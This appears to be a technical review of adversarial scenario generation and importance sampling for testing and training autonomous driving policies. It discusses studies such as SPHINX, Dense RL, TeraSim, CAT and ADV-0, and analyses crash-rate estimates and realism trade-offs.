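Language models can produce dangerous scenarios quickly, but recent results give little evidence of how plausible these are. In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to diagnose a driving policy's mistakes and a language model to write new scenarios that target them. Their filters reject physically impossible scenarios and those in which other vehicles break traffic rules. They say this excludes unavoidable collisions, such as those caused by a vehicle driving the wrong way into oncoming traffic.

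Yet "Wrong-way Driver" is one of the five situations in their tests. After retraining on SPHINX's scenarios, the four driving systems completed between 81% and 93% of these runs without an infraction, so most were evidently avoidable. This is a good argument against filtering scenarios by traffic rules, since real drivers break those rules and a competent driver can often cope when they do. Do and colleagues did not measure how realistic the scenarios are.

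*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns written descriptions into simulations of urban intersections. It reports that its adversary caused a collision in 70.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for an earlier method. After training against the adversary, the ego vehicle still collided in 39.9% of runs. These collisions may be unavoidable, or the ego vehicle may need more training, and the collision rate doesn't show which. PCASim saves a run to its scenario library only if the ego vehicle escapes. Collisions were certainly avoidable in those runs, but this rule leaves out avoidable collisions that the current software can't handle.

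The evidence for realism is also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues say they check realism by matching the distributions of time-to-collision and post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a point and another reaching it. They also use these measures to show that their scenarios are more dangerous than the earlier method's. The closer the distributions are to those of ordinary traffic, the less dangerous the scenarios can be by the same measures.

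### Realism against novelty

A traffic model learned from recordings can estimate how plausible behaviour is only from what those recordings contain. If a search is limited to common behaviour, it will miss a driver who reverses out of a motorway exit, even though people sometimes do this. If the model doesn't constrain the search at all, the test set fills with traffic that the vehicle will never meet, and engineers waste time fixing failures that don't matter. Those fixes may even make ordinary driving worse, as the tuning experiment with STRIVE shows. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes this tension between restricting the search too much and too little as a recurring one in the field.

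*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the adversary to the 20 movements that its traffic model rates as most likely at that moment, out of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. The adversary takes whichever of these brings it closest to the ego vehicle, unless a separate network predicts that the ego vehicle could then no longer escape.

Cui and colleagues say this guarantees realistic movements, but a series of fairly likely movements can add up to a very unlikely path. Suppose the likeliest movement always has a probability of 30%, and the adversary always picks one with a probability of 5%. After ten movements, its path is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, times less likely than the likeliest one. The limit can also rule out a sudden manoeuvre that would be plausible in the circumstances, because it excludes every movement outside the top 20.

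Measuring the tradeoff is difficult too. *CounterScene* (2026) compared several generators over eight to ten seconds. CTG, a conservative one, caused collisions in 2.0% of cases. STRIVE reached 15.3%, but its vehicles strayed further from their recorded paths, with a distance above 2.7 on the study's measure. CounterScene's own method reached 22.7% with a distance of 1.88, which the paper presents as avoiding the tradeoff. However, distance from a recording measures imitation rather than plausibility. An ordinary left turn gets a poor score if the recorded driver went straight. CounterScene also changes only one vehicle in each scene, which will tend to keep an average over all vehicles low.

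How strict the realism requirement should be depends on how the developer will use the scenarios. When searching for unknown failures, it seems better to accept some strange behaviour and have an engineer review the results, because a filter removes rare but real hazards without anyone noticing. When tuning software or comparing releases, strange scenarios do more damage, since nobody reviews each one and the software may adapt to all of them.

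### Crashes that nobody could avoid

One can reasonably object to discarding unavoidable collisions at all, because people can be hurt in them and the software can still affect how badly, as it did in the Chandler crashes that the Waymo Driver mitigated but did not prevent.

In the van example, the FSM driver can't stop in time, but it slows from 10 to about 6 metres per second before the impact, which removes around 60% of the collision energy. A system that never brakes would hit the van at full speed. CARS would not attribute either collision to the software, so its attribution rate would not show this difference. The average collision speed was also about 6 metres per second in the nuScenes collisions that the FSM driver could not prevent.

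Counting only collisions can hide a change for the worse. When Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner on both kinds of scenes, it had fewer collisions in the generated ones, but the average impact speed rose from 10.5 to 13.9 metres per second. These averages don't show whether the tuning only prevented the slower collisions or made some of the remaining ones worse.

A developer could keep plausible but unavoidable collisions in a separate test set and compare the software's impact speed with the reference driver's. Waymo's release tests already count likely serious injuries as well as collisions. The comparison is only useful when the reference driver has time to slow down, so it would still make sense to discard scenarios in which a car swerves into the ego vehicle from a metre away.

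## Estimating crash rates from deliberately dangerous simulations

Two driving systems might fail the same number of adversarial scenarios, yet one could crash a thousand times as often on the road because its failures occur in more common situations. To estimate a crash rate from these failures, testers have to weight each one by its probability under the base distribution and account for failures the search did not find.

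### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method is to draw scenarios at random from the base distribution, run them all and count the collisions. If m of N runs end in a collision, the estimated probability is m/N. Each run is like the toss of a heavily biased coin. It ends in a collision with probability p, so its variance is p(1 − p), and the average of N independent runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

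ε = √((1 − p) / Np) ≈ 1/√(Np)

Solving for N gives the formula quoted earlier, N = 1/(pε²).

To estimate a collision probability p with relative error ε, testers need to see about 1/ε² collisions, however rare collisions are. A relative error of 10% takes 100 collisions. If p is one in a million, that requires 100 million runs, which would take one processor more than three years at one second per run. If testers do fewer runs and see no collisions, they can still put an upper bound of 3/N on p, where N is the number of runs, but they can't tell whether p is just below that bound or a thousand times lower.

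### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Importance sampling replaces the base distribution with a sampler that produces more collisions. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x under the base distribution, Q(x) its probability under the sampler, and F(x) a marker that equals 1 if the scenario ends in a collision and 0 otherwise. Then:

p = Σ F(x) P(x) = Σ F(x) [P(x)/Q(x)] Q(x)

The last expression is the average of F(x)P(x)/Q(x) over scenarios drawn from Q. Testers can therefore run N scenarios from the sampler and estimate p as:

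p̂ = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

If the sampler draws a scenario 200 times too often, a collision in it counts as 1/200 of a collision. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, provided the sampler has some chance of drawing every scenario that ends in a collision.

Suppose again that p is one in a million, but the sampler produces a collision in one run out of ten and all the collisions have equal weights. Each weight must then be 1/100,000, because a tenth of that is one in a million. We only need to measure the share of runs that end in a collision, which is about 0.1. Estimating that share to within 10% takes (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.1²) = 900 runs instead of 100 million.

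Unequal weights greatly increase the number of runs needed. Suppose the sampler still produces a collision in one run out of ten, but 1% of those collisions account for half of the true collision probability. Each of these has a large weight because the sampler draws them rarely relative to how often they occur on the road. Reducing the error to 10% now takes about 25,000 runs. With only 900 runs, there is a 41% chance that none of these collisions appears, in which case the estimate will be about half the true value.

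### A precise but wrong answer

The problem is worse if the sampler leaves out a whole region of dangerous scenarios. Suppose cars cutting in account for a tenth of the failure probability, and pedestrians stepping out account for the rest. If the sampler never draws the pedestrian scenarios, 900 runs might produce 90 collisions, all from cut-ins, each with a weight of one in a million. The tester would report a rate of one in 10 million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10 million. The true rate is ten times higher, and more runs would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

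One check is to average the weights of all the runs, including those without a collision. This average should be close to 1. If the sampler leaves out 20% of ordinary driving, the average will be about 0.8. But the missing pedestrian scenarios, in which the car might crash 0.9% of the time, might make up only one in 10,000 ordinary drives. Leaving them out would lower the average only to about 0.9999, which is too close to 1 to reveal the omission.

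As another precaution, testers can draw one run in ten directly from the base distribution. The sampler can then produce every scenario, so the estimate is formally unbiased. But the first collision with a pedestrian would take about 11 million runs on average, so a tester who stops after a few thousand will almost certainly miss it.

People can cause such gaps by directing the sampler towards the hazards they expect. In the NASA poster *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino warn that common ways of speeding up these tests introduce "expert" bias. They propose learning the sampler from the failures themselves.

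### Learning a sampler for highway traffic

O'Kelly and colleagues did this for a simulated two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California, with the ego vehicle and five other cars. They modelled the other drivers' behaviour from highway videos by training two neural networks against each other, one to generate driving actions and the other to distinguish them from the recorded ones. They trained several such pairs and used the differences between them to define a probability distribution over driving styles, described by 404 numbers. They chose the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds by hand, with every car starting at between 10 and 20 metres per second.

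To find a good sampler, they used the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current sampler, which at first is the base distribution.
2. Run them and record the smallest time-to-collision in each.
3. Keep the most dangerous 1%.
4. Weight each of these by P(x)/Q(x), so that likelier scenarios count for more.
5. Shift the sampler towards their weighted average and repeat.

In an invented example, the only parameter is the speed of the car behind. Its base distribution is normal, with a mean of 15 metres per second and a standard deviation of 2, and the car causes a collision only above 23. Plain sampling would produce a collision in about one run out of 30,000. The fastest 1% of cars in the first batch average about 20.3 metres per second, so the method moves the sampler's mean to that speed. More than 1% of the next batch now exceeds 23. The method keeps only those cars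 and moves the mean to their weighted average, about 23.5. After two rounds, more than half of the runs end in a collision.

The method depends on a score that changes gradually as the danger grows. The first batch may contain no collisions, but some cars come closer to colliding than others, and the method uses these differences to determine which way to move the sampler.

Highway traffic is much harder because a scenario has hundreds of parameters, and its weight is the product of all their probability ratios. With 500 independent ratios, the weight is about 145 if each ratio is 1.01 and about 0.007 if each is 0.99. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore allowed the average of each driving-style number to move by at most 0.01. This also kept the other drivers reasonably human-like, but it limited which dangerous behaviour the sampler could learn to produce.

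### How much the highway study gained

The researchers tested two driving networks, one that relied mainly on lidar and an end-to-end one that used camera images and lidar. They reported that the learned samplers produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The table shows the estimated number of dangerous runs per million for the lidar network, with standard errors, at four time-to-collision thresholds.

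| Threshold | Plain sampling, 1.3 million runs | Plain sampling, 100,000 runs | Learned sampler, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15.0 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The learned sampler's advantage over plain sampling is largest for the rarer events, as the theory predicts. In the first row, the smaller plain sample contains only two dangerous runs. In the last row, the learned sampler is no more precise than plain sampling.

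These comparisons exclude the 100 batches of 5,000 runs used to learn the sampler. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have given a standard error of about 4.5 in the first row, half that of the learned sampler. The extra runs would matter less for rarer events, and fewer were needed for the camera-based network, where learning took 20,000 runs and the estimate used another 50,000.

The learned sampler's estimates are also somewhat low, with three of the four in the table below those from 1.3 million plain runs. For the camera-based network, all four are below the plain estimates, by 33% to 56%. Most of these differences could individually be due to chance, and the rows are not independent because they come from the same runs. Still, a sampler that rarely draws some kinds of dangerous scenario would produce this pattern.

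The choice of score also affected which dangers the sampler produced most often. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time-to-collision from the centre of the ego vehicle and stopped the simulation when the vehicle's body hit something. A sideswipe brings another car closer to the centre than a frontal or rear collision does, so sideswipes were frequent among the most dangerous runs. The estimates are probabilities of crossing a time-to-collision threshold on this stretch of highway, not crashes per mile.

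### Learning from weaker versions

The cross-entropy method works poorly when the only result of each simulation is whether the car crashed. If a batch contains no crashes, nothing indicates which scenarios came closer to one. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, from the AI company DeepMind, avoids this problem by using failures from less capable versions of the same system.

A driving network crashes more often early in its training than later. The DeepMind researchers recorded these crashes and trained a second network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They tested the method in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was any collision with a wall.

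To find a failure, the method draws many tracks from the usual distribution and runs the car only on the one with the highest predicted risk. For the median of five driving networks, finding a failure took 5 runs, compared with about 1,000 for random testing. The search took 1.1 minutes instead of 2.7 hours, and training the predictor took another five minutes.

To estimate the failure rate, the method keeps each track with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. On average, it keeps half of the tracks with a predicted risk of one in four, and one in a hundred of those with a risk of one in 10,000. If the car can crash on one attempt and succeed on the next from the same start, using the square root gives the estimate the smallest variance under certain conditions. It also still allows some testing of tracks with a low predicted risk.

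The sampler needed 750 runs to estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 11,000. This 14-fold gain is much smaller than the gain in finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover every kind of failure. The researchers checked the estimate against 5 million plain runs, so there is good evidence that the sampler didn't miss an important group of failures. A developer whose car crashes once in hundreds of millions of runs would need too many plain runs to make this check.

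The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in related ways. This is reasonable for successive stages of one training process, but a software update that introduces a new kind of mistake would break this assumption. The predictor would rate those scenarios as low-risk, the sampler would rarely draw them, and the estimate would often be too low. The researchers suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation, but it doesn't help if the new mistake is too rare for plain sampling to find.

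### Leaving out the uneventful steps

The Michigan method controls other vehicles throughout a drive instead of only choosing how the drive starts. At ten steps per second, a drive of a few minutes contains thousands of decisions for each vehicle, and very few of them affect whether a crash happens. The few useful examples are therefore lost among a huge number of uninformative ones, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) call the curse of rarity in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*.

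Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by training the adversary only on critical steps. A step is critical if something the other vehicles could do at that moment would change the expected outcome. They identified these steps with an approximate measure of the chance of a crash over a short period, such as the next second. For example, a step may be critical when a car alongside the ego vehicle is about to change lane, but not when the only other car on the road is far behind.

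The simulator still runs the non-critical steps, but the training algorithm discards them and links each critical step directly to the next. In one example, a car cut in and made the ego vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car changed lane and caused a crash. Dense reinforcement learning drops the 28 steps between the two manoeuvres, so it can more easily learn that the first set up the second.

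Feng and colleagues first tested this on the simpler task of causing as many crashes as possible. The method discarded every step from 80.5% of the drives and 99.3% of steps overall. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress with the full data, but the same algorithm learned to raise the crash rate when trained on only the critical steps. They proved that discarding truly uncritical steps does not bias the training signal, though in practice they had to identify those steps approximately.

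### When the adversary learns to hide crashes

When the goal is to estimate a crash rate, the adversary changes as little as possible. Almost all vehicles choose their actions with the probabilities learned from recorded driving. At a critical moment, the trained network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle will make one particular dangerous manoeuvre. This avoids the problem of multiplying hundreds of ratios, because every unaltered action has a ratio of exactly 1. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) had used a similar approach with hand-designed rules.

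Suppose a cut-in has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises this to 1 in 2. If the car cuts in, the weight of the run falls by a factor of 5,000. If it doesn't, the weight doubles. A crash that needs two such manoeuvres would have a weight of 1 in 25 million, but the pair would occur in a quarter of the runs.

The network's reward is zero for a run without a crash and negative for a crash, with a larger penalty for a larger weight. This should teach it to make the most likely crashes more frequent, which lowers their weights. But the network can also avoid the penalty by never causing some of these crashes. When Feng and colleagues trained it only on traffic that it controlled, the estimated crash rate was too low. They warn that such training can lead the network to leave out crashes that are difficult to evaluate.

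They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed adversary that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time and otherwise behaved naturally. The network could then no longer remove crashes from its own training data, and its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling.

### From simulated highways to a real car

The most thorough comparison used a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway. Plain sampling produced about 37 crashes in 234 million runs, a rate of 1.58 in 10 million. The trained adversary caused a crash in about one run out of 300, and reweighting gave the same crash rate as plain sampling, within the precision of the test. Feng and colleagues stopped sampling once the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate, which takes about 30 equally weighted crashes.

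| Test | Plain sampling (runs) | Trained adversary (runs) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

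If all the crashes in the first row had carried equal weight, about 9,400 runs would have been enough. The adversary needed almost ten times as many, so the weights must have varied considerably. The 2,100-fold reduction is still much larger than the gains in the highway study by O'Kelly and colleagues, although the two results aren't directly comparable because the events and their probabilities were different. The agreement with plain sampling supports the 2,100-fold figure.

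In the track tests, a real Lincoln MKZ drove among virtual cars. The open-source driving software Autoware controlled it on a 4-kilometre highway loop and at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. The car sent its position by radio to a simulator, which moved the virtual cars in response and sent back their positions. The researchers also drew the virtual cars into the images from the real car's front camera. The average communication delay was 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 mph covers about a metre.

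This set-up includes the real car's brakes, steering and computing delays, and virtual collisions cause no damage. But the information about other traffic comes from a simulator, so the tests provide little evidence of whether the car would have detected a real vehicle in the same place. They also don't show whether a simulated failure would recur with physical obstacles.

The reduction of more than 100,000 times applies to estimating the crash rate in simplified traffic. The researchers expected to need around 10,000 laps with the detailed traffic model, too many for a university team, so they replaced it with a simpler model that adds random variation to standard formulas for following other cars and changing lanes. The 156 and 117 tests therefore don't show that about 150 laps would be enough with realistic traffic. With so few tests, missing one crash with a large weight could also make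 the interval too narrow.

### TeraSim and unknown dangers

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) turned the Michigan approach into an open-source traffic simulator that can connect to CARLA and to complete driving systems. It adds "adversities" to ordinary traffic, such as a pedestrian running a red light or a driver who fails to yield. Each has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver might fail to brake when the vehicle ahead is within 20 metres and moving at least 5 metres per second slower. Sun and colleagues adjust the probabilities to match real crash statistics, and can then use the trained adversary to make the events more frequent. The simulator can also add roadworks, and traffic adapts to the closed lanes.

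The TeraSim paper claims that the simulator can uncover "unknown unsafe events", and demonstrates this with Autoware. A car cut in sharply, and Autoware braked hard to a complete stop. After the other car had driven away, Autoware accelerated very slowly. The driver behind failed to react in time and hit it.

Autoware avoided the first danger, but its slow recovery exposed it to a second, and a test that ended after the cut-in would have missed this. Sun and colleagues say that the ego vehicle was not the main cause of the crash, but that its caution contributed. A developer could investigate whether Autoware needed to stop at all.

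Still, only the combination was "unknown", because the researchers had defined cut-ins and inattentive driving in advance. TeraSim can find unexpected sequences of such behaviours, but not dangers that depend on behaviour or conditions missing from its model. The paper also doesn't compare TeraSim with a good set of fixed scenarios, so this example is its only evidence that conventional tests miss such events.

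Sun and colleagues then estimated Autoware's crash rate in about 6,000 runs, giving its planner perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects. They estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, or one every 240 miles. That is more than 2,000 times the average human rate they use for comparison, 1.86 crashes per million miles.

The gap is too large for sampling error to explain, but the comparison is weak. The human rate is a real-world average, while Autoware drove in a simulator without perception errors. Running a model of an ordinary human driver in Autoware's place would have been more informative. The result is also an easy test of the estimation method. At one crash every 240 miles, plain sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 24,000 simulated miles, so estimating the crash rate of a system this weak hardly requires importance sampling.

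### Errors in the base distribution

All of these methods estimate the crash rate that plain sampling would give in the same simulator. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals that rate. An unbiased estimate can still be far from the crash rate on real roads if the base distribution is wrong.

Errors in P(x) carry over into each weight, and several errors can multiply. If a crash requires both a cut-in and an inattentive driver behind, and the model assigns each half its true frequency, the estimate is a quarter of the true rate. Running more simulations doesn't reduce this error.

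Errors in simulating ordinary driving can also distort the estimated crash rate. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one car circulating in a roundabout while another is about to enter. If the simulated distances between such cars differ from those on the road, the estimate can be too low. Suppose failing to yield causes a crash only when the gap is under 10 metres, and such gaps occur in 5% of real entries but 1% of simulated ones. The simulator will then produce a fifth of the crashes it should, even if simulated drivers fail to yield as often as real ones.

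Matching a simulation to real crash statistics helps, but it doesn't fully determine how often dangerous situations occur. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles after another car cuts in. That rate could come from a dangerous cut-in every 1,000 miles that drivers fail to handle one time in 1,000, or from one every 10,000 miles that they fail to handle one time in 100. A driving system that fails one time in 500 would crash every 500,000 miles in the first case and every 5 million in the second. Crash records alone can't distinguish the two cases, because they leave out cut-ins that didn't end in a crash.

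Recorded driving can supply some of the missing information, but it includes few or no examples of the rarest behaviour. Drivers may also behave differently around automated cars, for instance by cutting in more often once they learn that the cars always brake. O'Kelly and colleagues note that their highway data contain no information about how people interact with automated vehicles.

Using the same base distribution for two software versions does not guarantee that their ranking is right. Suppose the estimates are two crashes per 10 million runs for version A, all after cut-ins, and three for version B, all at motorway exits. If cut-ins are three times as common as the model assumes, version A has six crashes per 10 million runs and is more dangerous than version B.

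Testers can check how sensitive an estimate is to the choice of base distribution. If they save each run with its probability under the sampler, they can recalculate the weights for a different base distribution without repeating the simulations. They could, for example, triple the frequency of cut-ins and see whether the same software version still looks safer. This works less well if scenarios that the sampler rarely drew are common in the new distribution.

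O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can find dangerous scenarios efficiently even when the base distribution is inaccurate. But neither their sampler nor recalculated weights can add failures that the simulator cannot produce. If the simulator doesn't model camera glare, crashes caused by glare contribute zero to the estimated rate, whatever probabilities the testers choose for the traffic.

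## Training driving policies on generated failures

Simulated failures can also be useful training data, especially for learned driving policies, which are networks that turn a description of the scene into a path or into steering and braking. Many of these policies learn by imitation, in which training adjusts the network until its output matches what a good driver did in the same scene.

### What recordings of good driving leave out

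Good drivers rarely drift half a metre out of their lane, so recordings of them hardly ever show how to get back. A network that imitates them will still drift at some point, because no network copies perfectly. It is then in a situation its training data did not cover, so its next action is likely to be worse.

Suppose a policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step drive. If it recovers at once, it spends an average of 0.1 steps off course. If it never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course. For a small error probability ε and a drive of T steps, the average is εT with immediate recovery and roughly εT²/2 with none, so failing to recover adds more time off course on longer drives.

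*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it encounters, and the learner then trains on these examples together with the earlier data. The paper tested this in a racing game. On a public road, the method would require letting a partly trained car make mistakes such as drifting towards the kerb.

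### Adding swerves and collisions to recorded drives

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, created such situations artificially. The training data contained about 26 million examples from 60 days of driving. The network received a top-down drawing of the road, traffic lights and other road users, so it did not have to learn perception. Even so, pure imitation produced a policy that got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

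Bansal and colleagues also found that a network can learn to act on the wrong cue. In a recording, a car approaching a stop sign is already slowing down, so a network that receives its own past motion may learn to brake when it is already slowing rather than when it sees the sign. Such a network doesn't start braking when it drives by itself. They therefore hid the past positions in half of the training examples.

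To teach recovery, ChauffeurNet took a recorded stretch of driving, moved the car at its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. It then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the new position, to the original end. It discarded paths that curved too sharply but kept those that hit another car or left the road, and added training penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. Each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, so that the network would not learn to swerve. The final version also switched off the imitation part of the training loss for a random half of the examples.

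They tested the policies in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started off-centre on the approach to a bend, the plain imitation policy never recovered and the final one always did. The final policy hit a parked car in 10% of runs, compared with about half for the earlier versions, but it handled slow traffic worse than one of those versions. In the two runs with the largest speed difference, it tried to pass the car ahead and grazed the edge of the road.

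Bansal and colleagues also compared each policy's planned path with the human driver's, without letting the policy drive. Plain imitation scored better on this measure, although it drove far worse. They ran the final policy on a real car and reported the same behaviour as in simulation, but gave no failure rates. They acknowledged that the policy was not yet fully competitive with conventional planners.

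### Selecting harder scenes

A developer can also enrich the data by selecting difficult recordings, without altering them. Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) inspected a random sample of Waymo's data in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* and estimated that the Waymo vehicle was the only road user moving in half of the scenes.

They trained a difficulty model to predict, from a ten-second recording, whether planners under development would have a collision or near miss in simulation. They used it to sort more than 5 million recordings into ten equal groups, then trained imitation policies on different selections of the recordings. The table gives results for 20,000 ordinary test scenes. A failure means that the policy collided, left the road or left the route, and progress is the distance it covered relative to the recorded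 driver's.

| Training data | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Hardest hundredth | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |
| Even mix, shifting gradually to harder scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Training on all the data was no better than training on a random tenth of it, so more ordinary driving added almost nothing. Training on the hardest tenth reduced collisions, but on easy scenes the policy was no better than one trained on the random tenth, and it left the road or the route more often. The gradual mix had the lowest overall failure rate of these selections.

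*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), another Waymo study, combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The policy lost reward whenever it came within a metre of another road user or the edge of the road, and it learned everything else, such as smooth steering, by imitation. The researchers trained it on the hardest tenth of their data and tested it on the hardest hundredth of a separate set. It failed in 2.6% of these test scenes, compared with 4.2% for the better of two imitation methods and 4.3% for reinforcement learning alone.

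On the full range of test scenes, the combined policy failed in 2.8% and the better imitation policy in 2.5%, so the gain was confined to difficult driving. The simulator may have contributed to this. Lu and colleagues used log replay, and in 15 of the 40 combined-policy failures they examined, a replayed vehicle hit the policy's car because the car had departed from the recording. The same happened in 6 of 40 failures of the imitation policy.

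### CAT: generating attacks on the current policy

A fixed set of hard scenes becomes less useful as the policy learns to handle them. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) generates new adversarial scenarios throughout training, each aimed at the current policy. It keeps the first second of a recorded scene and gives one other vehicle a new path for the remaining eight seconds.

Let A be the other vehicle's path and E the ego vehicle's. CAT looks for paths that are likely given that a collision happens, and uses Bayes' rule to split this probability into three parts:

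P(A, E | collision) ∝ P(A) × P(E | A) × P(collision | A, E)

The first part is how likely the other vehicle is to take that path in ordinary traffic. A network trained to predict traffic movements supplies 32 candidate paths and their probabilities. The second is how the ego vehicle would respond. CAT uses the policy's five most recent paths through the same scene for this, because a model of human driving would misjudge a half-trained policy. The third is 0 if the two paths never overlap. If they first overlap at time step k, it is 0.99ᵏ, which gives later overlaps less weight because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

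CAT adds up each candidate's results over the five ego paths and picks the candidate with the highest total. This requires comparing only 32 × 5 = 160 pairs of paths, without running the simulator.

In an invented example, the other vehicle has a 70% chance of staying in its lane, a 6% chance of merging gradually and a 1% chance of swerving sharply. Staying in lane causes no collision and scores zero. The merge hits four of the five ego paths at step 40, so with the paths weighted equally it scores 0.06 × 0.8 × 0.67 = 0.032. The swerve hits all five at step 10 and scores 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009. CAT picks the merge because it has the highest score. Once the policy has learned to yield, its recent paths no longer collide with the merging vehicle, so the merge scores zero and CAT picks the swerve instead.

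The second part of the formula is the weak point because the recent paths come from earlier runs and don't include the policy's response to the new attack. On 100 test scenes, CAT caused a collision in 91% when the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path, but in 69% when a trained policy could respond. STRIVE achieved a similar 66% against that policy, but it is too slow for a training run with thousands of scenes because it needs about 153 seconds per scene, compared with 3.3 for CAT.

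Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch by reinforcement learning on 400 scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested them on another 100. The policies received 72 simulated laser distances instead of camera images.

| Training scenes | Crashes, replayed traffic | Route completed, replayed traffic | Crashes, CAT attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% |
| Attacks by a hand-written rule | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% |
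| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| Attacks updated during training (CAT) | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that updating the attacks helps, since CAT had fewer crashes on both tests. The hand-written rule steered the other vehicle onto the ego vehicle's route without checking whether a driver would do that. Training against this rule also reduced crashes, but it made the policy so cautious that it covered much less of its route. All four policies still drove very poorly, and none of the attacks involved pedestrians or cyclists.

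### ADV-0: an attacker that learns

CAT's traffic model stays fixed during training. As the policy improves, its remaining failures may require behaviour that this model almost never proposes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains the attacker as well. It treats driver and attacker as players in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss:

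max over θ, min over ψ: J(π_θ, P_ψ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the driving policy π and ψ for those of the attacker, which determines the traffic P. J is the policy's expected total reward in that traffic. Training adjusts θ to raise J and ψ to lower it. CAT's stated objective is similar, but in practice it scores only collisions. ADV-0 also rewards its attacker when the policy stalls at a junction or leaves its route.

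To keep the attacks plausible, ADV-0 penalises the attacker for departing from a model of ordinary traffic. The ideal attacker under this penalty chooses a path A with probability

P*(A) ∝ P₀(A) × exp(−J(A)/τ)

where P₀ is the traffic model and J(A) is the reward the policy would earn against that path. The temperature τ controls how strongly the attacker favours harmful paths. A path that is ten times rarer in ordinary traffic is equally likely to be chosen if it costs the policy an extra 2.3τ in reward. In the experiments, a value of 0.1 worked best. Near zero, the attacker always picked the worst path and overwhelmed the policy early in training, while at 5 it attacked almost at random.

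The attacker approaches this ideal by preference learning. For each scene:

1. It proposes several paths for the other vehicle.
2. A quick geometric formula estimates the policy's reward against each, using the policy's recent paths.
3. Training makes the more harmful path in each pair more probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original traffic model.

The policy then trains against the updated attacker, and the two continue to train in turn. When two paths were compared, the quick formula's choice of the worse one matched full simulation 80% of the time.

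ADV-0's developers tested the trained policies against several attackers. One was SAGE, a generator from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025). These crash rates are averages over six reinforcement-learning algorithms:

| Test traffic | Trained on recordings | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
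| ADV-0 attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE attacks | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| Hand-written attacks | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

Training with ADV-0 reduced the crash rate by 8.5 percentage points against its own attacker and by 7.6 to 9.7 points against the three attackers it had not trained with. This is good evidence that the policy learned more than how to handle one attacker. The paper also says that policies from other methods degrade against unfamiliar attackers, but the averages hardly support this, since the CAT-trained policies crashed slightly more often against CAT than against the unfamiliar SAGE.

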